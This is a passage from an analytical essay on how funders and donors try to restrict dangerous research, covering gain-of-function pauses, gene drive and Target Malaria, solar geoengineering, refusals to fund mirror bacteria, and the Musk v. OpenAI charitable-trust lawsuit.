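The Gates Foundation's 73-month grant to Wisconsin ran until about November 2015, more than a year into the federal pause. Nothing in the public record suggests that the foundation paid for halted work, but the pause would not have prevented it from doing so. When Boston University was criticized in 2022 for a coronavirus study, its officials said the federal rules did not cover the work because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

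The 2026 policy narrows this gap a little. Any institution that takes federal money for life sciences must tell its main federal funder each year about risky work that others pay for. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such work would take new legislation. The ban also leaves out purely computational research, such as designing a new biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

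A rich private patron could therefore replace NIH for a researcher willing to move to a laboratory without federal grants. Few virologists would want to move, since most depend on universities that could not survive without federal money. The rules are probably effective more because of this dependence than because of their wording. A patron who provides only a small share of a laboratory's budget cannot rely on such dependence to enforce its own conditions.

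### Collecting viruses in the wild

Looking for unknown viruses in animals doesn't make any virus more dangerous, so the gain-of-function rules hardly applied to it. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme led by Washington State University. Teams in up to a dozen countries were to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, and expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. They would then pick out those most likely to infect people.

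Supporters thought that countries would respond faster to an outbreak if they already knew which viruses were circulating nearby. Critics feared that collectors might catch a virus in the field or bring one back to a poorly run laboratory. Some, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, worried more about what would happen if the work succeeded, because a public list of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would help anyone who wanted to start one. Health agencies could do little with the list, since nobody develops and tests vaccines for thousands of viruses that may never infect a person.

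The agency ended the programme in 2023, about two years in, after officials came to doubt that the benefits justified the risks. The public learned of the decision that September. The agency did not need a finding of misconduct or a new rule to end the programme, and most of the money was still unspent. Because it paid in instalments, it could stop the work before it had produced most of what critics feared.

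### Did the research help?

Defenders of the H5N1 studies point out that governments had been unsure whether to take the strain seriously until the experiments showed that it could spread through the air between mammals. Scientists who help the World Health Organization choose flu strains for vaccines argued in 2014 that such findings helped them judge which poultry viruses deserved a candidate vaccine first. MERS researchers said the funding pause had delayed work on animal models they needed for testing drugs and vaccines, and NIH granted exemptions, which suggests that it agreed. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology made a similar argument about the 2026 policy. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he said that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting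 research that helps prevent and treat illness.

Critics such as Lipsitch accept that the experiments produced knowledge, but doubt that it changed much. Few countries test enough birds, or test them fast enough, to catch a dangerous mutation before it spreads. A mutation that matters in one strain may have no effect in another. Vaccine makers work from viruses already circulating, and researchers can learn much from safer methods, such as studying isolated proteins or strains that cannot cause a pandemic.

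The critics seem to have the stronger argument on flu vaccines. The case that the research helps surveillance is better, but the evidence mostly shows that experts consulted the findings, not that the findings changed their decisions. Before funding the work, NIH could have asked applicants who expected to improve surveillance to name the agency that would use the result, the samples it would check and what it would do differently. If no agency will say that it would act on the result, the funder has good reason to doubt that the knowledge is worth the danger.

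## Limits agreed before a technology exists

By the time NIH began writing special terms for influenza research, two laboratories had already made the viruses it was worried about. Funders who act earlier face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, jobs and investments depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers called this the Collingridge dilemma.

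Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A funder can follow this advice by paying for a small trial before a large one, but only if a failed trial has no lasting effects.

Funders tried to set early limits on gene drives, solar geoengineering and mirror bacteria. Gene drive funders agreed on rules for proceeding, solar geoengineering funders attached conditions to particular experiments, and several potential funders of mirror bacteria research refused to support it.

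### The gene drive principles

A gene drive passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half, so it can spread even if it does the animals no good. Suppose that 1% of the mosquitoes in a region carry a perfect drive that does them no harm, and that they mate at random. A young mosquito lacks the drive only if both its parents lacked it, so each generation squares the share without it. That share falls from 99% to 98%, then 96%, and is about 8% after eight generations. Real drives would spread less effectively, partly because populations can develop resistance, but a small release still may not stay small.

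The work is also cheap enough for a few people to attempt. According to *Harnessing gene drive* (2017), small groups of scientists may now be able to alter entire wild populations without anyone else's agreement. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, recounts that Kevin Esvelt, who pioneered the modern method in 2013, soon argued against using it for profit, at least until proper safeguards existed and it had been shown to work against malaria.

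In 2016 the US National Academies concluded that the evidence did not yet support releasing gene drive organisms, but that the possible benefits justified laboratory work and tightly controlled field trials. Thirteen of its 32 recommendations were for funders. Wellcome's *Gene Drive Sponsors and Supporters Convening* (2017) reports that about 20 organisations that supported the research, or were interested in it, met in Washington the following March. *Principles for gene drive research* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2017), published that December, set out the sponsors' response, which 13 organisations had endorsed. A later review, listed in the GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *Guiding Principles*, puts the number of endorsing organisations at 16.

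The five principles cover the quality and public value of the research, its safety and governance, openness, engagement with affected communities, and training in the countries where releases might happen. Researchers who take a signatory's money should follow biosafety rules, assess ecological risks, report results promptly and share data. They must also budget for consulting the public.

The published text describes no penalty for signatories who break their pledge, and it names no experiment that they must refuse to fund. Three of the four authors worked for the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the Foundation for the NIH. These organizations wanted the research to succeed, and one stated aim was to "mobilize and facilitate progress". The lead author, the philosopher Claudia Emerson, called a ban "a terrible idea" in McMaster University's *McMaster philosopher leads the creation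 of principles to guide genetic modification*.

That position was reasonable in 2015, when malaria was killing about one person a minute. But signing was voluntary, so a careless foundation could decline, and one that already wanted careful research gave up little by signing. The principles probably did more to standardise good practice among willing sponsors than to restrain anyone.

### Target Malaria and Burkina Faso

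Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London, was the best-known project these sponsors supported. The Gates Foundation provided its core funding, and Open Philanthropy gave it $17.5 million in 2017. The consortium hoped eventually to use a gene drive to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa, and planned to work toward this in stages.

In 2019 Target Malaria released several thousand genetically modified male mosquitoes in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso. They were sterile, so they could not pass on the modification. The next stage used fertile males whose offspring are mostly male, because only female mosquitoes bite. These males could pass on their modification, but without a gene drive it should fade from the population over time. A gene drive would come later, if regulators allowed it.

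In July 2025 two national agencies and an ethics committee approved the second stage. Target Malaria reported that the villages at its field sites had also agreed, and that it had carried out one small release on 11 August. A week later the authorities sealed its insect facilities. On 22 August the government ordered the project to stop all activities in the country. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* quotes the research ministry as promising to destroy the remaining samples.

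The ministry gave no reason, according to *Burkina Faso suspends Gates Foundation-backed Target Malaria project*, a news report. Adegoke (2025), in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub*, reported that local campaigners had called the project a danger to the country's health sovereignty. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which opposes the work, alleged that the project had used intimidation to obtain consent. Target Malaria's account contradicts the Centre's on whether the villagers agreed freely. There was also a political reason to expect trouble, since the military government had been pressuring other foreign-backed organisations, according to AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025).

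The sponsors had pledged to engage the communities most affected by the research. Target Malaria said it had the agreement of villages and regulators, but it still lost the government's permission within two weeks of the release. A private patron's promise to consult people gives it no right to continue when a government objects.

The staging still worked as Collingridge would have wanted. Because the released mosquitoes carried no drive, the government could end the experiment and expect its traces to disappear. The order to stop came eleven days after the August release, which would have been too late if the mosquitoes had carried a working drive.

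Target Malaria kept its programmes in Ghana and Uganda. According to TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*, Burkina Faso's cases fell by 32% that year, and its health minister credited nets, preventive drugs, vaccination and other ordinary measures. The decline may make the government less inclined to invite the project back, though it doesn't show that a gene drive would be useless, since nobody has released one there.

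### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted in 2025 that such methods could reduce temperatures relatively quickly but could have a wide range of unintended consequences. Many people who worry about climate change fear those consequences, and also fear that governments might use the technology as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Some of them have funded research on it anyway, because they think a desperate government may one day try it and someone should find out beforehand what would happen.

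Harvard's SCoPEx experiment was the best-known result. Donors to the university's solar geoengineering programme included Bill Gates, the Hewlett Foundation and Open Philanthropy. The researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. That was too little to affect the climate, and critics worried more that the experiment would make solar geoengineering seem normal.

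Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019 but kept the power to decide. The first flight, planned for June 2021 in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and instruments without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them. In March 2021 the committee recommended that the researchers suspend the flight until they had talked to people in Sweden, and the researchers complied. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

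A committee without formal power stopped an experiment that posed almost no physical danger. It could do so because Harvard had publicly committed to outside review and would have lost much of its credibility by ignoring the committee.

Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, had much less credibility to lose. In 2022, without consulting the public, it launched balloons from Mexico carrying tiny quantities of sulphur dioxide, and it later sold "cooling credits" to customers. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, hopes to sell governments reflective particles and the means of spreading them. It raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to about $75 million.

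Public funding also resumed. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, announced the projects in its climate cooling programme, worth about £57 million. A few involved small outdoor experiments. ARIA required researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor experiment. It also banned toxic materials and required any effects to be short-lived or reversible. As at Harvard, an independent committee advises on the experiments, but ARIA can also withhold payment from a team that breaks the conditions.

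By October 2025 Stardust had raised about as much as ARIA's whole programme would spend, and ARIA's conditions do not apply to it. SCoPEx's donors could defend their project as a way to have careful researchers study the subject, but when it stopped, they could not prevent others from pursuing it. This does not show that the cancellation led to the commercial firms, since Make Sunsets launched its first balloons two years earlier. But it does suggest that a patron's conditions matter less once someone else sees a product in the technology.

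### Mirror bacteria before the warning

In 1992 scientists pointed out that an organism built from mirror-image molecules would be immune to attack by normal life, but the idea seemed too remote to worry about.

Public funders treated mirror life as an interesting challenge. In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest bold ideas to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was "cool" and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation awarded a grant that year to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives the grant's value as $4 million, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives it as $3 million. Chinese, German and European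 Union funders also supported mirror biology.

Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, was trying to identify catastrophic biological risks. Someone on its biosecurity team suggested examining mirror life, and in 2019 it began funding Esvelt to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt came to suspect that nobody had properly investigated the danger. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake in them. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted found one.

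A larger group then spent months trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 grant. In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). Most had started out sceptical, and some had had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria.

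They feared that immune systems, which mostly recognise invaders by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control them. An escaped strain could then infect people, animals and crops, and nobody could recall it. They also rejected making a weakened version for study, because others could copy the method without the safeguards.

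They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted", and that funders announce they would not support it. They wanted no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicines. They estimated that creating mirror life would require large investments and probably at least ten years.

### Who has refused

Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have since said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that designs and manages research funds, published its refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

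International bodies have mostly issued advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but none was in place when Ireland surveyed the field in February 2026. The next month, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that by July the World Health Organization had published an explainer on the risks, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association had jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. The British government also promised to work on the problem. Advocates were still discussing a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention.

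The refusal seems to have held so far. In 2025 Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small group interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported that no research group was known to be trying. That November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical.

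Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that some short mirror molecules do provoke strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist, told Ornes that the threat was about "position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity. They may be right, but funders don't need to settle the question before refusing to fund mirror bacteria. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* finds no beneficial application that would offset the risks. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living organism, so if the warning turns out to be wrong, the main loss from refusing will be an interesting experiment.

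A harder disagreement is about research that has other purposes but would bring mirror bacteria closer. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, argues that some of this research could lead to better ways of making medicines, and that broad restrictions are premature. But funders who have refused only projects intended to create mirror life could still pay for nearly all the steps towards it. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, therefore wants the limit set well short of creating the organism, so that someone who slightly exceeds it does not put everyone at risk. Such a limit would protect people better, but more funders would object because they would be giving up useful research.

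### When joint refusal can work

In principle, one willing funder can defeat a joint refusal. Suppose that *n* funders could each afford the work, and that each independently has a probability *p* of paying for it. The probability that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, that probability is 77% for five funders and 8% for fifty.

The cost of the work determines how many funders could support it. Thousands of people could pay for a $100,000 experiment, but few could support a project that needs large sums for ten years. The prospect of profit raises *p* and also brings in investors who would never have considered giving a grant.

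| Field | Funders | Cost | Closeness of profit | What happened when new money arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives | About twenty organisations at the 2017 meeting, with the Gates Foundation prominent | Low in the laboratory, higher for years of field trials | Distant for malaria, since the people who would benefit are mostly poor | No test, because the sponsors had agreed to proceed |
| Solar geoengineering | A few philanthropists, then governments and venture investors | Low for a small test, probably billions of dollars a year to cool the planet | Close enough for start-ups to raise money | Companies went ahead without Harvard's review or ARIA's conditions |
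| Mirror bacteria | A few public agencies before 2024 | Large investment over ten years or more | None in sight | No sign of it by late 2026 |

The funders of work on mirror bacteria had the easiest case in nearly every respect. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) adds that mirror bacteria appear to offer little strategic advantage or peaceful use, whereas countries wanted nuclear weapons for strategic advantage and some people expected nuclear explosives to have peaceful uses. Scientists in China, Europe and the United States could therefore agree to give up mirror bacteria without a rival gaining much.

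This could change. Glass, who now opposes making mirror life, told Noema in *The Doomsday Organism* that he can imagine a drug company promising to build a completely safe version and asking the public to trust it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues for acting before scientific progress or geopolitical incentives make prevention much harder. The present refusals have lasted two years, but hardly anyone has wanted to break them in that time. They would be more convincing evidence if a funder had been offered a profit and still refused.

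Funders can also make it harder to go back on a refusal by agreeing on a procedure in advance. Life science funders who sign the NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) commit to reviewing projects for safety and security before funding them. A programme officer who must do this review is less likely to approve a dangerous project by mistake. The procedure does little to stop a funder who understands the danger and wants to fund the project anyway, and only a law can bind a funder who never signed.

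### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI, like mirror bacteria, takes a great deal of money to develop. High costs ought to help a joint refusal by limiting the number of possible funders, but the expected profits from AI have attracted so many investors that the costs no longer have this effect. Anthropic alone raised more than $107 billion in November 2026, and no group of safety-motivated patrons could have prevented that by withholding their own money.

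Powerful AI resembles gene drives in that its promised benefits are large and its consequences would reach people who never agreed to them. Most sponsors in that position would rather set rules for going ahead than refuse. But Target Malaria could test its methods on mosquitoes whose modifications would fade from the population, while a laboratory that publishes a powerful model's weights can't get them back.

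Solar geoengineering is probably the closest match to AI. In both fields, some people fund research because they expect others to go ahead without them, and both now include companies whose investors never accepted the early donors' conditions. But no company yet makes much money from cooling the planet, while AI developers already had products and investors when they declined to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

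A joint refusal would have been easier when DeepMind and OpenAI were seeking their first funding. They had few likely funders, several of whom knew one another, and profits were far off. But those funders did not agree that building powerful AI was a mistake, and many expected enormous benefits from it. Google could also have paid for the work without them, as it later did at DeepMind. A refusal might have delayed the work, but large technology companies would have had to join for it to do much more.

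Donors might still be able to refuse funding for a narrower set of projects. Funders of mirror biology could give up the organism and keep the useful molecules because the organism had little value of its own. The same may be true of some AI projects. For example, few honest customers would pay for a system trained specifically to design more transmissible pathogens. It is harder to separate the dangerous parts of a general model because customers often want the same abilities that make it dangerous.

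## What a donor can enforce: Elon Musk and OpenAI

In 2015 Elon Musk was one of the few people both rich enough to start an AI laboratory and afraid of what one might build. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and he did not want Google to develop powerful AI alone. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who later heard his lawsuit, wrote in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever decided that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence, and that a foundation should own the result and use it for the good of the world.

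### Thirty-eight million dollars

The four men founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit corporation, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. In its certificate of incorporation, which stated its purpose, OpenAI ruled out private gain and promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing meant publishing its work for anyone to use, but the words "when applicable" left OpenAI to decide when to do so.

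OpenAI announced that its donors had committed $1 billion, but it received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, according to its request for a ruling without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). Musk gave about $38 million of this, though press reports such as Fortune (2025) had put the figure at around $45 million. He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and part of 2017, and paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. If OpenAI received all of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, which came with a board seat, Musk and Open Philanthropy together supplied about half of its donations.

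Nobody has produced a gift agreement stating Musk's conditions. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had presented a contract or a decisive document. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted donations, and Musk, who had access to them, did not object. The clearest restriction in the record concerns some Tesla cars. Musk named four employees to receive them, and OpenAI complied.

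### The dispute of 2017

By 2017 the founders thought building powerful AI would take more money than donors would give. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour adding a for-profit company. On 20 September Musk wrote to them that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through another board member.

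In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he and Sutskever wanted OpenAI to become a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the non-profit, because if they converted three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Musk's ultimatum was his strongest means of pressure, but it got him two friendly messages rather than an amendment to the certificate or a signed promise. Although he kept paying the rent, OpenAI also pointed out that he had stopped his large payments in August, a month before the ultimatum, so he could not have made them in reliance on the September assurances.

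In early 2018 Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, with Tesla serving "as its cash cow". The others did not agree, and he resigned from the board that February. He promised to keep advising and donating, and paid almost $10 million more in rent.

### The search for other money

Altman testified that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and put it in "a very difficult place", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial exhibits partly support him. In November 2017, after Musk had stopped his quarterly payments, Brockman and Sutskever presented ways of raising more from donors. By January 2018, Altman was working on a new fundraising structure. In March, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether the big donors knew and could not imagine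 they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

But the founders had started worrying about capital before Musk stopped paying, and he gave far less than they later raised. At $20 million a year, he would have needed 50 years to match Microsoft's first investment. Losing him probably made them look for investors sooner, but they would very likely have looked eventually even if he had kept giving at that rate.

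In March 2019 OpenAI announced a *capped-profit* company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and the non-profit, which controlled the company, would receive a share of the profits only beyond it. The limits were high:

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
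| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

A cap that rises by 20% a year doubles in about four years. An OpenAI witness put the overall cap for the 2019 company at more than $250 billion, so the non-profit's share of the profits was a long way off. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the non-profit. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap.

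The 2019 deal with Microsoft also limited openness. Microsoft could choose one model to sell exclusively for a year, and OpenAI could not open-source that model in the meantime.

OpenAI later planned to replace this structure. Musk asked the court to block an early version of the plan, and the judge refused in March 2025. The final version closed that October. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation and left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

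The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plans for more than a year. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had changed the structure after substantial negotiations with them, including confirming that the non-profit would stay in control. The attorneys general also secured a rule that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions, and a foundation committee with the power to halt a model's release. No donor to OpenAI is known to have obtained terms this strong. But the terms depend on the foundation's directors being willing to overrule the company, and when the deal closed, nearly all of those directors also sat on the company's board.

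### When a gift becomes a trust

A gift to a charity for a specific purpose may create a charitable trust, but an unrestricted gift does not. In California, such a trust requires an intention to create it, some property and a charitable purpose.

Musk argued that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. OpenAI replied that these conditions only repeated its own public commitments. Every gift to a charity carries such commitments, so OpenAI considered Musk's an ordinary unrestricted gift.

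The judge disagreed with OpenAI about the law, noting that money given to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the hospital does medical research anyway. A donor can therefore turn part of a charity's existing mission into a binding condition. She left the question of whether Musk had done so to be decided at trial.

Her rule seems right, because anyone who gives to OpenAI presumably approves of its stated mission, and if approval were enough, nearly every donor could claim to have created a trust. But the rule depends heavily on what a donor said at the time. Musk needed to show that he had made the mission a condition of his gifts, and without a gift agreement he had to rely on old emails and his own testimony.

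### Who may sue

Even a donor who has created a trust may be unable to sue to enforce it, because the traditional rule leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California has loosened that rule. In 1964 its supreme court allowed suits by people with a special interest in a trust, such as trustees. In 2005 an appeal court let the donor of a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, sue over the gift, which was to pass to another medical school if the university did not meet the terms.

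Judges also consult the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law. Under its 1959 edition, a person who created a charitable trust could not sue on that basis alone, but under the 2012 edition that person can. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer edition and let Musk proceed, although OpenAI objected that no California court had endorsed the change. Her ruling is one trial judge's reading of a disputed question, so a donor in another court may not get the same result.

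Musk had also made his position harder by giving indirectly. His first payments went through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later ones went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money, while the donor can only advise where it should go. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given it no cash and had no power to attach conditions. The judge held that he could still sue, because the intermediaries had followed his advice and sent the money to OpenAI.

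Musk tried two other routes, and both failed. He asked California's attorney general for permission to sue as a *relator*, a private person who brings a case in the attorney general's name, and the attorney general refused. The judge also dismissed the claims he tried to bring on the non-profit's behalf, because the statute he relied on lets only a charity's current directors sue for breach of trust. Musk had stopped being a director in February 2018.

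### The trial

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024 and eventually brought 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims before the trial began on 27 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*. He still accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping with the breach.

In January, Musk's lawyers named one remedy, a payment of more than $100 billion from the OpenAI non-profit to Musk. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, he asked instead for the defendants' gains to go to the non-profit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the non-profit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, and undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI called the change a legal ambush and noted that Musk's own expert on non-profits had said his concern was with earlier restructurings.

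Tabios valued the suit at $150 billion. Musk's damages expert estimated $134 billion, about 3,500 times what Musk had given. The expert multiplied the company's value by the non-profit's share, then by the part of that share he credited to Musk. Until April, Musk sought a remedy that would have taken a very large sum from the charity he accused others of stealing.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts came with no strings attached and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reported. They also argued that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the wrong or should have. His claims therefore failed if that date fell before August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. The record gave the jury several dates to consider:

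| Date | What happened | What Musk said or did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | The founders argued about a for-profit company | Began to suspect that they were swindling him, by his own testimony |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP | Did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced OpenAI LP | Asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| September 2020 | The press reported that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3 | Publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft" and made his last rent payment |
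| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion | Concluded that the charity had been "stolen", by his own testimony |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him too little. In a March 2019 email about OpenAI LP, Altman wrote that investors understood "they should never expect a profit", even though the company's largest investor could soon earn 20 times its money. Musk's argument has some force, because a donor may have no obvious time to sue when a charity changes in small steps. If he had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the non-profit still controlled everything and that nobody had yet lost anything.

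On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware, she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot".

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, or whether OpenAI breached one. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive". Savitt is right that the jury made a finding of fact about what Musk knew or should have known. But the jury never considered OpenAI's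 conduct, so the verdict does not vindicate it.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, since appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. He may also have to wait, because a party can usually appeal only after a final judgment on all claims, and she had left antitrust and other claims for a second phase. His company xAI filed an appeal in July 2026, but in a separate trade-secret suit (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

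### Safety and control

Musk's supporters can cite his conduct as evidence that profit was not his only aim. He gave $38 million to OpenAI's non-profit, took no shares in its for-profit company, and paid the rent for more than two years after leaving the board. In September 2017 he demanded that his co-founders either keep OpenAI a non-profit or do something else without his money.

OpenAI gave the jury a different account. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company and stopped funding it when they refused. OpenAI's lawyers said he had used his family office to register a company meant to become OpenAI's for-profit version. Musk himself testified that he left after the others decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. In notes from September 2017, Brockman described a chance to "get out from Elon" and worried that accepting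 Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose".

Brockman had his own financial interests. In the same notes he asked himself what would "take me to $1B", and at the trial he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion. His notes are still good evidence that control was at issue in 2017, because he wrote them for himself long before anyone sued.

In 2023 Musk founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI. In early 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reports that Musk's lawyers accidentally made it possible to introduce potentially damaging evidence about the bid. Savitt called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

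The two accounts are compatible, because someone who fears what others will do with powerful AI may sincerely believe that he should control it himself. Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control such a technology, "no matter how good their intents are". Whatever Musk's motives were, his fear of Google led him to fund one new frontier developer, and after quarrelling with it he started another. In the race model described earlier, each new competitor gives the others a reason to take less care.

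### What Musk could have put in writing

A short gift agreement in 2016 would have prevented most of Musk's legal difficulties. It could have restricted the money to open research by a non-profit and made it a breach to move most of the staff or intellectual property into a for-profit company. It could also have given Musk the right to sue and required OpenAI to notify him of any such move. He would have known when he had to act, and OpenAI could not easily have argued that the gifts were unconditional.

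To keep OpenAI a non-profit, Musk needed a condition on how the research could be used, or a rule that the charity could not transfer it without an outsider's consent. A right to get his money back would have achieved much less, because Microsoft's first $1 billion could have repaid everything he ever gave 26 times over, and OpenAI would probably have been glad to pay. Other donors might have disliked giving one man a veto over transfers, and his co-founders, who feared his control, might have refused it. But he was in a better position to ask in 2016, when they depended heavily on his money, than at any later time.

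Without such an agreement, a donor who suspects a breach has to act quickly. Musk could have complained to the attorneys general in 2019, when OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, and he would not have needed standing to do so. They might have declined to act, but in 2025 the same two offices obtained changes from OpenAI that Musk's lawsuit did not.

Musk's board seat gave him more power over OpenAI than he seems to have realised. As co-chair he could argue and vote against a restructuring, and as a director he could sue over a breach of trust without proving that his gifts were conditional. He resigned a year before OpenAI announced the company he later went to court over.

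## Board seats and ethics boards at DeepMind and OpenAI

Musk bought a stake in DeepMind before he helped found OpenAI, and the stake gave him even less power than his gifts to OpenAI did. In 2012 he told Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed. Hassabis replied that AI was among the things that might cause such a collapse. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million to monitor the company. Shen (2017) quotes him telling CNBC that he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence". He had also invested in another AI company, Vicarious, and said in the same interview, transcribed in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, that he was not really looking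 for a return.

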